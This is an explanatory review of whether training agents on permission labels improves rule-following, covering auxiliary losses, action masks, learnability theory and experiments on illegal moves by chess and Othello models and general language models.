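# Does training agents to predict which actions are permitted make them follow rules more reliably?

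## What it means to train an agent on permitted actions

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action. The situation, called the state, might be a chess position, the view from a car's cameras, or a user's message to a chatbot. The corresponding actions would be a move, a turn of the wheel, and a reply. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action a in a given state s. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that computes a score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

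Many agents must follow rules that determine which actions are allowed and which are forbidden in each state. A designer can convey these rules through demonstrations, rewards or permission labels. Demonstrations are records of what an expert did in many states, and behaviour cloning trains the policy to reproduce the expert's actions. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase it. Permission labels are training labels that explicitly mark a given action in a given state as allowed or forbidden. Permission supervision means training a model to predict these labels, or the content of the rules, in addition to its main task.

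Training an agent to predict which actions are permitted is meant to help it choose permitted actions, even in states unlike those in its training. But predicting and choosing are separate abilities, and whether learning the first improves the second depends on how the two kinds of training interact in the network.

### The joint objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. With permission supervision the loss has two parts:

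L = L_main + λ·L_permission

L_main is the loss for the task itself, such as the behaviour-cloning loss. L_permission grows with the errors in the predicted permission labels, and the weight λ sets how much those errors count. An extra objective like this is called an auxiliary loss, an old idea in machine learning. An early example in deep reinforcement learning is *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), which trained a game-playing agent to control the pixels on its screen and predict its next reward while it learned to play. The reward predictor served only to shape the features the agent's policy relied on.

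Those features live in the shared encoder, the layers whose output serves both the policy and the permission classifier. Suppose the encoder, with parameters θ, turns the state into a list of features h. The policy computes its logits as z = Wh, and the permission classifier computes its own scores as u = Vh. The gradient, which is the direction in which each parameter would raise the loss, is then for the encoder

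∂L/∂θ = (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ · [Wᵀ·∂L_main/∂z + λ·Vᵀ·∂L_permission/∂u]

Both losses appear in it. The gradient for W, however, contains only L_main. So permission labels change the features available to the policy and have no direct say in how the policy uses them. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point about the agent of Jaderberg and colleagues, and adds that an auxiliary loss with too large a weight can bend the features towards the auxiliary task. If the encoder comes to represent "this move exposes the king", W can exploit that, provided the main loss gives it a reason to. If it doesn't, the classifier can be right about every action while the policy goes on choosing forbidden ones. (The separation is less clean in a language model that writes its verdicts as ordinary text, because there the two tasks share the output layer as well.)

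A second complication is that an agent with permission supervision may break fewer rules simply because it is a better agent overall. In a lecture on auxiliary objectives from *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, Machado (2025) suggests that they help partly because they give the network more gradient to learn from early in training, and partly because they act as regularisation, which limits overfitting. Neither effect has anything to do with rules. To tell whether the improvement comes from learning about permissions or from these general benefits, we would need to compare the agent with one that had an equally rich auxiliary task about something else.

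### Ten actions, four of them allowed

A small example shows what information the network gets from each kind of training. In a state with ten actions, an untrained policy gives each a probability of 0.1. The rule permits four of the actions, and the expert takes one of those four.

The behaviour-cloning loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's action. Its gradient on each logit is the action's current probability, minus one if the expert took that action. With ten actions at probability 0.1 each, the gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the expert's action and +0.1 for each of the other nine. Training steps go against the gradient, so the expert's action becomes more likely and the other nine become less likely, all by the same amount. Three of those nine were legal, but their gradient is the same as that of the six illegal actions.

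The permission classifier has ten outputs, one per action. A sigmoid turns each output's score into a probability between 0 and 1, independently of the other outputs. The gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the label, so if all ten probabilities start at 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 for each of the four allowed actions and +0.5 for each of the six forbidden ones.

A reward gives information only about the action the agent tried. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions and a reward of +1, where the gradient is 0.75 for the action tried and −0.25 for each of the others. The signs are reversed because the paper uses the gradient of a quantity to be maximised. With ten actions and the same reward, trying the expert's action gives exactly the same pattern as cloning. The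 last column shows the stranger result when the agent tries a forbidden action and receives −1.

| Action | Cloning: gradient on the policy's logit | Permission classifier: gradient on its own output | Reward of −1 after a forbidden try: gradient on the policy's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's choice (1, allowed) | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Other allowed actions (3) | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
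| Forbidden action tried (1) | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Other forbidden actions (5) | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The penalty makes the tried action less likely and every other action slightly more likely, including the five that are also forbidden. The agent has to try each of those separately to be penalized for it. If a forbidden action earns a reward of zero, this simplest form of the method produces no gradient.

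A cloned agent can still learn to avoid forbidden actions. If training repeats this state often enough, the probability of the expert's action approaches one, and that of every other action, including the six forbidden ones, falls close to zero. Demonstrations in many different states also give some indirect evidence about the rules, since an action that experts take freely in one kind of position and never in another is probably forbidden in the second. The disadvantage of cloning appears in new states, where the policy is unsure and spreads its probability over several actions, because it was never trained directly to separate the four permitted actions from the six forbidden ones, as the permission classifier was.

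How much this matters also depends on the learning method. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions that have several correct answers, of which the learner sees only one. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, as behaviour cloning does, can fail on such questions even when the rule for correctness comes from a limited class of candidate rules. The paper gives a different algorithm that learns from the same demonstrations, without labelled wrong answers, and answers nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

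### Why good examples can leave a rule open

E. Mark Gold published the classic result on learning from examples of one kind in 1967. He studied languages, treated as sets of permitted strings, and a rule is likewise a set of permitted state-action pairs. A learner receives examples one at a time and after each one guesses which language, out of a known collection, they come from. It has identified the language "in the limit" if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes. Gold compared learners that see only strings in the language with learners that see every possible string, labelled by whether it belongs. A learner with labels can identify any language in quite rich classes, but a learner with only positive examples cannot do so even for the regular languages, which are the ones a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

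Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a plain version of the proof, which can be illustrated with rules about how many passengers a lift may carry. Suppose the possible rules are "at most one", "at most two", and so on, plus "any number". A teacher first shows the learner only trips with one passenger. The learner must eventually guess "at most one", or it would fail when that was the rule. The teacher then adds trips with two passengers until the learner guesses "at most two", then adds trips with three, and so on. If the learner keeps revising its guess for ever, it never settles on a rule, even though the trips fit "any number". If it stops revising, the teacher can keep to a rule that fits all the trips and that the learner has got wrong. This problem goes away if trips are labelled as allowed or forbidden. The learner can then guess "any number" until it sees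 a trip labelled as forbidden, and after that guess that the limit is the largest load it has seen labelled as allowed.

If an agent sees only demonstrations of permitted actions, some later demonstration will contradict a guess about the rules that is too strict, but none will contradict a guess that is too permissive. As Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) explain in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a larger set that contains the true one is consistent with every positive example.

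Gold's result assumes that the examples contain no mistakes, that every permitted case eventually appears, and that the order may be the worst possible. The learner has unlimited time and must find exactly the right rule. The collection of candidate rules must contain an infinite nested chain, like the one for the lift, and the rule that covers the whole chain. No built-in preference or strategy lets a learner succeed with such a collection. Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to these collections and never to a single rule, however complicated, because a learner with only one candidate succeeds trivially. If the collection is finite, identification in the limit is always possible, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Language Generation in the Limit* that no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. For example, if the candidates are "all strings" and "all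 strings of even length", any number of even-length strings fits both.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a more optimistic result. For any countable list of infinite candidate languages, an algorithm can learn from positive examples alone to produce new valid strings, as long as it doesn't have to name the language. It keeps narrowing its output until everything it produces is inside the true language, so it may end up producing only a small part of what is valid. They extend the result to a setting with prompts, which is closer to an agent that must respond to its current state. An agent can therefore, in principle, keep to a rule that it could not state. However, Karbasi and colleagues show that deciding whether a generator ever leaves the permitted set is exactly as hard as identifying the set from positive examples. It becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate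 sets once the checker also has examples labelled as not permitted. The optimistic result about generation also doesn't hold for every notion of safety. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) prove that safe generation in their model is at least as hard as ordinary identification.

Robotics researchers have met the same gap in practice. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) notes that inferring safety constraints from expert behaviour typically yields constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do. It therefore uses demonstrations from many different tasks, which show more of what the rule allows. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) instead generates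 the missing negative examples. It trains a policy to produce trajectories that might break the constraint, selects those far enough from the demonstrations, and gives them to a classifier as examples of forbidden behaviour.

### From classifying to choosing

Gold's result is about what examples can reveal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the two abilities directly. They divide a model's plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write err for the total probability that the model puts on errors. They then use the model itself as a classifier, counting an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test set for this classifier is half valid examples from the training distribution and half errors picked uniformly at random. If err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid")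 is the share it gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model assigns to outputs above the threshold and their probability in the training data.

Twice err_iiv equals the share of valid data below the threshold plus the share of all errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model's total probability on these errors is at least the second share. The model's total probability below the threshold is within δ of the first share. Valid outputs below the threshold account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

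A version of the bound with prompts covers agents that choose actions in many states. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones, and sets the threshold at one divided by that same smallest number. If every state looks like the ten-action example, the ratio is 4/6 and the threshold is 1/6. The untrained policy gives every action a probability of 0.1, so as a classifier it rejects all ten and gets half the test set wrong. Its δ is zero, so the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, while its actual error rate is 0.6. If classification error falls below a third, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The bound is informative when forbidden options vastly outnumber permitted ones, as in the paper's example of a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

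The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, error-free training data, and prompts drawn from the same distribution in training and testing. It also effectively assumes that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual pretraining loss tends to make δ small, but later reinforcement learning can undo this. They also discuss unfamiliar prompts, which the theorem does not cover, as another source of error.

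The inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate but no upper bound. The classifier in it is the policy's own probabilities compared with a threshold, not a second output attached to the same encoder. An agent whose policy cannot separate valid from invalid options will produce invalid ones. Adding a separate permission classifier, even a very accurate one, does not lower the bound unless the policy itself also learns to separate them.

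### Masks, penalties and auxiliary losses

Designers also use permission labels in other ways, which studies do not always distinguish. One is to build an action mask, a filter that sets the probability of disallowed actions to zero before the agent chooses, usually by replacing their logits with a huge negative number. As long as the mask is correct, the agent obeys the rule no matter what its policy has learned, which may be very little. Masking the six forbidden actions in the ten-action example leaves four with a probability of 0.25 each, so cloning now gives gradients of −0.75 for the expert's choice, +0.25 for the other three allowed actions and zero for the six masked ones. Huang and Ontañón point out that, because of these zero gradients, the policy receives no information about the masked actions in that state. This is why experiments that remove the mask after training are of interest.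 A mask also requires a program that can check the rule while the agent is running. Such a program takes only a few lines of code for chess, where the rule is exact, but nobody has one for considerate driving.

A penalty puts the rule into the reward, as in the last column of the table. This method needs no rule-checker after training, but the agent learns that an action is forbidden only by trying it, and the right penalty size is hard to choose. On their smallest game map, Huang and Ontañón's agents with the largest penalty made no invalid choices but also earned no reward.

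The auxiliary loss, whose gradient passes through the shared encoder, needs labels only during training and leaves the agent free to choose any action afterwards. The classifier it produces can also serve as a mask. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018) describes a related method, in which constraints learned from positive and negative demonstrations limit what a reinforcement learner may try. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) uses one classifier for both the auxiliary loss and the mask. These two uses are easy to confuse in reported results. If a learned mask blocks forbidden actions, the agent's compliance is evidence about the classifier, and the agent must be tested without the mask to find out whether the policy itself has changed.

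### Impossible actions and forbidden ones

Much of the experimental work concerns actions that cannot succeed. *CWM* (2026), which trains a language model to score actions for agents in simulated environments, defines an invalid action as one that the agent could attempt but that will fail or produce no physical change. Walking into a wall is the standard example. Running a red light is a different kind of action because it is prohibited but still succeeds, and the car arrives earlier.

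Labels for impossible actions are easy to collect because the environment supplies them whenever an attempt fails. Labels for forbidden actions have to come from a person or a written rule, and people may disagree about them. An agent that wastes a turn on an impossible action usually loses reward, so ordinary training for the task already discourages the mistake, but a forbidden action may be the most rewarding one available. Kim and colleagues build their method on this, looking for highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen and didn't. A better record on impossible actions is therefore weak evidence about forbidden ones, where the main loss can conflict with the permission labels. Illegal moves in a board game are an intermediate case. The game software treats them as impossible, but they break a convention, and a model that writes its moves as text can still produce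 them.

### Measuring whether an agent keeps to a rule

The violation rate is the share of an agent's own choices that break the rule when no mask is applied. For an agent that always takes its most probable action, this is the share of states in which that action is forbidden. A related measure is the total probability that the policy puts on forbidden actions, averaged over states, which equals the expected violation rate of an agent that samples actions from its policy. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if one allowed action has a probability of 0.28 and each of six forbidden actions has 0.12, the most probable action is allowed, but an agent that samples breaks the rule 72% of the time. When actions are steering angles or paragraphs of text, there are too many to add up, so researchers generally have to let the agent act and count the violations.

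Neither number means much without a measure of over-refusal, which is declining or avoiding actions that the rule allows. An agent that always stands still may have a violation rate of zero. For a permission classifier, over-refusal is the share of allowed actions it predicts are forbidden; for a chatbot, it is the share of acceptable requests it turns down. Over-refusal is harder to define for a policy, because choosing one allowed action always means passing over the others. The sensible test is whether the agent avoids an allowed action when the task calls for it, and a drop in task success is often the only sign that it does.

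All of these can be measured out of distribution, in situations that differ in kind from those in training, such as a larger board, an unfamiliar city, or a request in a form the model has never seen. Comparing the results with those from training situations requires care, because the proportion of allowed actions may change too. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, an agent can normally command about two units, whatever the size of the map. An agent that picked a map square at random would miss them 87.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 99.7% of the time on a 24×24 map, so part of any rise in violations would come from the map size alone.

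## Chess models trained only on good moves

Chess provides the strongest evidence that an agent can learn rules without permission labels. The rules are exact, a short program can check any move, and a chess engine can supply hundreds of millions of demonstrations that never break a rule. Most of the rules concern how each kind of piece moves, but the rule that players may not leave their own king open to capture depends on the whole board. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must therefore end the attack immediately, and a piece that shields its king from an attacker is "pinned" and can't move out of the way.

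In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer by behaviour cloning on about 525 million positions from games on the website Lichess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, had scored every legal move in each position, and the highest-scoring move was the label. The network takes in the position as a string of characters and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. Nothing in the training data marked a move as illegal, and at test time the researchers took the network's most probable move without an action mask.

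### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions, less than half a percent of the data. In these positions, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and the player exchanges it for another piece. The training data then contained no such positions, so they could serve as out-of-distribution tests.

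The tests also included positions that no ordinary game can reach. Some had the usual pawns but a shuffled back row, with or without the restrictions of a variant called Chess960. The most extreme had two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. Each test set had about 1,000 positions.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top ten |
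| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Starting positions with any shuffled back row | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
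| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Legality held up much better than quality of play, but part of the fall in quality is due to the types of position tested. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move, while a starting position has several good ones, so the network can differ from Stockfish there without playing badly. Starting positions also have at most 20 legal moves, so it is easy to choose one of the top ten. A 2026 version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, also contrasts reliable rule-following with weaker strategy.

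The legality result for shuffled back rows is less impressive than it looks, because most of the network's moves were pawn advances, which are legal whatever the order of the pieces behind the pawns. The opening moves that Mészáros and colleagues list for the 959 Chess960 positions add up to 851 pawn advances, 74 legal knight moves and 34 illegal moves. If the illegal moves were attempts to move back-row pieces, as seems likely, only about two thirds of the network's back-row moves were legal.

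The errors on the knights-and-rooks boards are more basic than missing a pin. Black has only a king there, so White can't be in check and none of White's pieces can be pinned. Unless White moved its king next to Black's, every illegal move must have broken a basic rule, for example by landing on a square one of White's own pieces already occupied. Still, nine in ten moves were legal, even though these boards look nothing like normal chess positions.

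On the unusual puzzles, by contrast, all four illegal moves involved pinned pieces. The network still made legal moves in almost all of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece on the board. In one of the four failures, the illegal queen move would have been checkmate if the queen had not been pinned. Evidently, the features that make a move attractive can sometimes outweigh those that make it illegal.

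### How legality developed during training

Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the network's choices as it learned. On one ordinary puzzle, the untrained network spread its probability almost evenly over the board. It first learned to move only pieces of its own colour, and later settled on the correct piece, a knight. Across 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 unusual puzzles, its most probable move became legal on the ordinary boards before the unusual ones. The total probability on legal moves then rose in the same order. Most of these changes happened in the first million of ten million training steps.

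The paper interprets the rise in total probability as the network coming to identify all the legal moves, but the measure can't establish that. A network that put all its probability on a single legal move would get a perfect score. Behaviour cloning in fact pushes towards this, as in the ten-action example, so a legal blunder and an illegal move may both end up with a probability near zero. The result is closer to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator, which produces valid outputs without being able to name the full set. (Whether such a network also represents the state of the board internally is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly in the simpler game of Othello.)

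### From single moves to whole games

A small chance of an illegal move on each turn becomes a much larger chance of at least one over a game. If each move is legal with probability p, the probability of n legal moves in a row is pⁿ. At 97% per move, the chance of 40 legal moves is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. At 99.6% it is about 85%, and at 90.2%, the rate on the knights-and-rooks boards, it is under 2%.

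This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every move. Real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so more games would have none. Suppose the network always moved legally in nine games out of ten and only 70% of the time in the tenth. Its average would still be 97%, but at least 90% of its games would contain no illegal moves.

Mészáros and colleagues also measured legality in full games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. If moves are again assumed to be independent, the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row is about 97% in standard chess and 77% in Chess960. The Chess960 legality rate makes the network look better than it is, however, because Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, and by then the position may look more like standard chess.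 In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% of moves were legal, which gives about a 19% chance of 40 legal moves in a row. The network also played Horde badly, finishing last in a tournament with five versions of an engine built for chess variants.

The paper suggests that pawn promotions may explain why the network fell short of 100% in standard chess, since 0.29% of the boards it faced there were of a kind removed from training. These boards probably account for only a small part of the gap. If the network made illegal moves on 3% of them, as it did on similar boards in the test sets, that would explain about a tenth of its illegal moves. The network must then also make mistakes on ordinary boards, but on fewer than one in a thousand, so a test set of 1,000 positions can easily miss them.

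### Why the training objective matters

The data and the training method came from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which studied how well a network could play chess without searching ahead. Ruoss and colleagues compared several training objectives, including behaviour cloning and action-value prediction. An action-value network receives a position and a move, and predicts the probability of winning after that move. To play, it scores the moves one at a time and picks the highest-scoring one. A separate program supplied the list of legal moves, so in normal play an action mask kept the network from choosing illegal ones.

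In a side experiment, Ruoss and colleagues tested how often each kind of network chose a legal move without that help, using 1,000 boards from each of three sources. The cloned network chose a legal move on 100% of opening positions, 99.6% of puzzles and 99.5% of ordinary test positions. The action-value network did so on 0%, 10.5% and 0.5%, respectively. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move picked at random from the 1,968 would be legal about 1.5% of the time.

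Neither weaker play nor a lack of information about legal moves explains the action-value network's result. In a comparison of smaller models with the mask in place, the action-value model solved 83.3% of puzzles and the cloned model solved 65.7%, though the action-value model had trained on about 30 times as many examples. The action-value network's training data also contained every legal move in every position, while the cloned network's contained only one per position.

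The losses differ in how they treat moves that are missing from the data. A cloned network's softmax runs over all 1,968 moves, so each training example pushes down the probability of every move except Stockfish's. A legal move that loses probability in one position will gain it in some similar position where it is the best move, but a move never gains probability from positions where it is illegal. Over hundreds of millions of positions, this teaches the network to separate most illegal moves from the moves Stockfish might play.

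The action-value network's softmax runs over ranges of winning probability for a single move, so raising one move's score does not directly lower the scores of others. Stockfish has no value for illegal moves, so the training data included none, and the network's scores for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate. If it scores even one of the more than 1,900 illegal moves above every legal move, it will choose an illegal move. Puzzles may have been a partial exception because they often contain a winning move with a score close to the maximum, which an illegal move is less likely to exceed by chance.

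An objective can therefore teach a rule implicitly if it makes all actions compete for probability and the demonstrator never breaks the rule. Stockfish never plays an illegal move, but a network that cloned a demonstrator who sometimes broke the rule would learn to break it too. When an objective scores each action separately, the designer has to add a training signal for the forbidden ones. For the action-value network, the designer could include illegal moves in training with a value of zero, which would amount to adding permission labels.

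Unlike some other chess studies, these experiments did not compare cloning with cloning plus permission labels, so they don't show whether the labels would have helped. They do show that there was little room for improvement on ordinary boards, and that most of the remaining room was on the strangest ones.

### The effect of the training positions

Behaviour cloning produces legal moves reliably with some training datasets but not others. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter language model, using only positions paired with their best moves. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions produced a legal move in 98.5% of test positions from checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 54,681 positions from games between copies of Stockfish did so in only 28.3%, and the version trained on both sets did so in 99.5%.

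Tang attributes the gap to the kind of positions in the training data. The experiment can't separate this from the number of positions, because the weak version had far fewer and they came from games instead of puzzles. The weak version also trained for a twentieth as long in total, but with so few positions it would still have trained on each one thousands of times, and this repetition evidently didn't make up for the lack of variety.

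### Illegal moves by general language models

General language models also learn by predicting what comes next, with a softmax over all possible continuations. But chess is a tiny part of their training data, and much of the chess on the internet is move lists and commentary rather than positions paired with best moves.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker asked several of these models for the best move in each of 1,500 positions. A third were openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side, and the rest from placing the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. The table gives the share of answers without a legal move.

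| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

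The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and an end square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between the companies' models mean little. Claude's last figure is inflated because its answer hit a length limit on 200 of the 500 random boards, and Pleiss and colleagues counted any answer without a legal move as illegal. Excluding the cut-off answers, the rate is 54.3%.

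Pleiss and colleagues argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a model that had mastered them might need longer on a strange board but should not make more illegal moves. That is reasonable, but the random boards were also harder because the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar openings, and a player in check usually has few legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move on 21.9% of the random boards with check and only 0.9% of those without. Check does not explain the whole difference, since GPT-4o's rate in positions without check still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random boards.

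Mészáros and colleagues' network and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both usually follow the rules about how pieces move, and many of their remaining errors involve the safety of their own king. Their violation rates aren't directly comparable, because the boards differ and GPT-5 had an average of about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per random board to work out its answer.

A model can also have a low legal-move rate because it gives answers in a format the software can't read. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had language models play full games under several conditions. In the standard mode, without a list of legal moves, OpenAI's o3 gave a legal move in 47.3% of its answers. The software couldn't read another 51.1%, and only 1.6% were readable but illegal moves. Giving ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking the list cut its illegal moves from 8.7% to 0.3% and its unreadable answers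 from 16.9% to 2.1%.

*ChessBench* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a version of Claude Opus, whose legal-move rate rose from 8% to 73% when it received a list of legal moves. An AI wrote this report, so it is a weaker source. Working out which moves are legal is apparently the main difficulty for these models, but not the only one. A model can ignore a list in its prompt, unlike a mask, and *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes models that requested the legal moves, received them, and then played a move that wasn't on the list.

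## Othello and taxi-route models: what a model that acts legally has learned

An agent may rarely break a rule because its network has learned the rule in a form that works in any state, or because it has learned which actions usually follow one another in familiar sequences. Both lead to the same behaviour until the agent reaches a state unlike those in its training. The chess networks that Mészáros and colleagues tested received the whole board as input. The models in this section receive only a list of earlier moves or turns, so they have to infer the current state to determine which actions are permitted. Researchers can then check whether a model has inferred the state and whether its choices depend on the result.

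### Random games and expert games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its training data contained no board positions or statement of the rules.

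One version of the Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. On games held back from training, the random-game version's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Random games make better demonstrations of the rule than expert games because they include all the moves it permits. In the ten-action example, a random player would choose each of the four permitted actions a quarter of the time. Averaged over many visits to that state, the cloning gradient would be 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 for each permitted action and +0.1 for each forbidden one, which separates the two groups much as permission labels would. Expert games separate them less clearly because an expert avoids bad legal moves as consistently as illegal ones.

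Memorizing whole games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million random games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. This model's most probable move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

These figures describe the model's first choice, but it makes illegal moves more often when its moves are sampled. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the random-games model play 1,000 games by drawing each move according to its probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. If the model had made illegal moves at its first-choice rate of 0.01%, fewer than 1% of games would have contained one.

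The comparison between the two versions of Othello-GPT is seriously flawed because the random dataset was about 180 times larger. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make a fairer comparison in chess, also using models given only move sequences. They trained one model on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games. On unseen games of the kind each was trained on, the two models chose legal moves at almost the same rate, 96.3% and 96.4%. Much of the gap in Othello may therefore come from the difference in the amount of data.

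Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play Black from openings in its own training data. Against an opponent making random legal moves, the model trained on expert games made an illegal move in 72.4% of games and the one trained on random games did so in 60.9%. The lower rate is not clear evidence that random data is better, because the model trained on random games also wrongly predicted that the game was over in another 34.5% of games, compared with 9.9% for the expert-trained model. Those games ended early, so it had fewer chances to move illegally.

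A high legality rate can depend on familiar positions. A model of the same size, trained on 16 million human games, chose legal moves more than 99.8% of the time on unseen games. Balogh and Jelasity tested it against an opponent that always played whichever legal move led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The model failed, by moving illegally or ending the game wrongly, in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each player. Training on random games did not prevent these failures. A model trained on ten million random games failed against the same opponent in 97% of games, although fewer than half of all its games ended in an illegal move.

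### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether Othello-GPT represents the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations, while the network stays fixed. These probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% error of probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were much more accurate on the trained models, with error rates of 1.7% for the random-games model and 9.4% for the championship model, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

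*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a nonlinear probe might itself be computing the board from a record of the moves. The poor result on the untrained network is some evidence against this, and a later finding is stronger. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. A "mine" disc is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so finding its colour means combining its label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With the new labels, a linear probe in Cao and colleagues' experiments classified 99.4% of squares correctly.

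An accurate probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on square E6, and the researchers want the network to proceed as if it were black. They repeatedly adjust the activations x by

x ← x − α·∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error measured against the edited board and α is the step size. This changes the activations until the probe reports a black disc. The researchers repeat the edit in each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original disc from information they had not changed.

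They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted an error for each illegal move included and each legal move missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its predictions made before the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the network's predictions depend on its internal board, and it can apply the Othello rule to boards that can't have appeared in its training.

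Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe on equal numbers of legal and illegal moves to tell whether the latest move in a sequence was legal, and it was right 89% of the time. But the probe reads the activations after the move has entered the sequence, so it measures whether a violation can be detected afterward, not whether the network uses legality to choose moves. Cao and colleagues leave for future work the editing experiment that could test whether it does.

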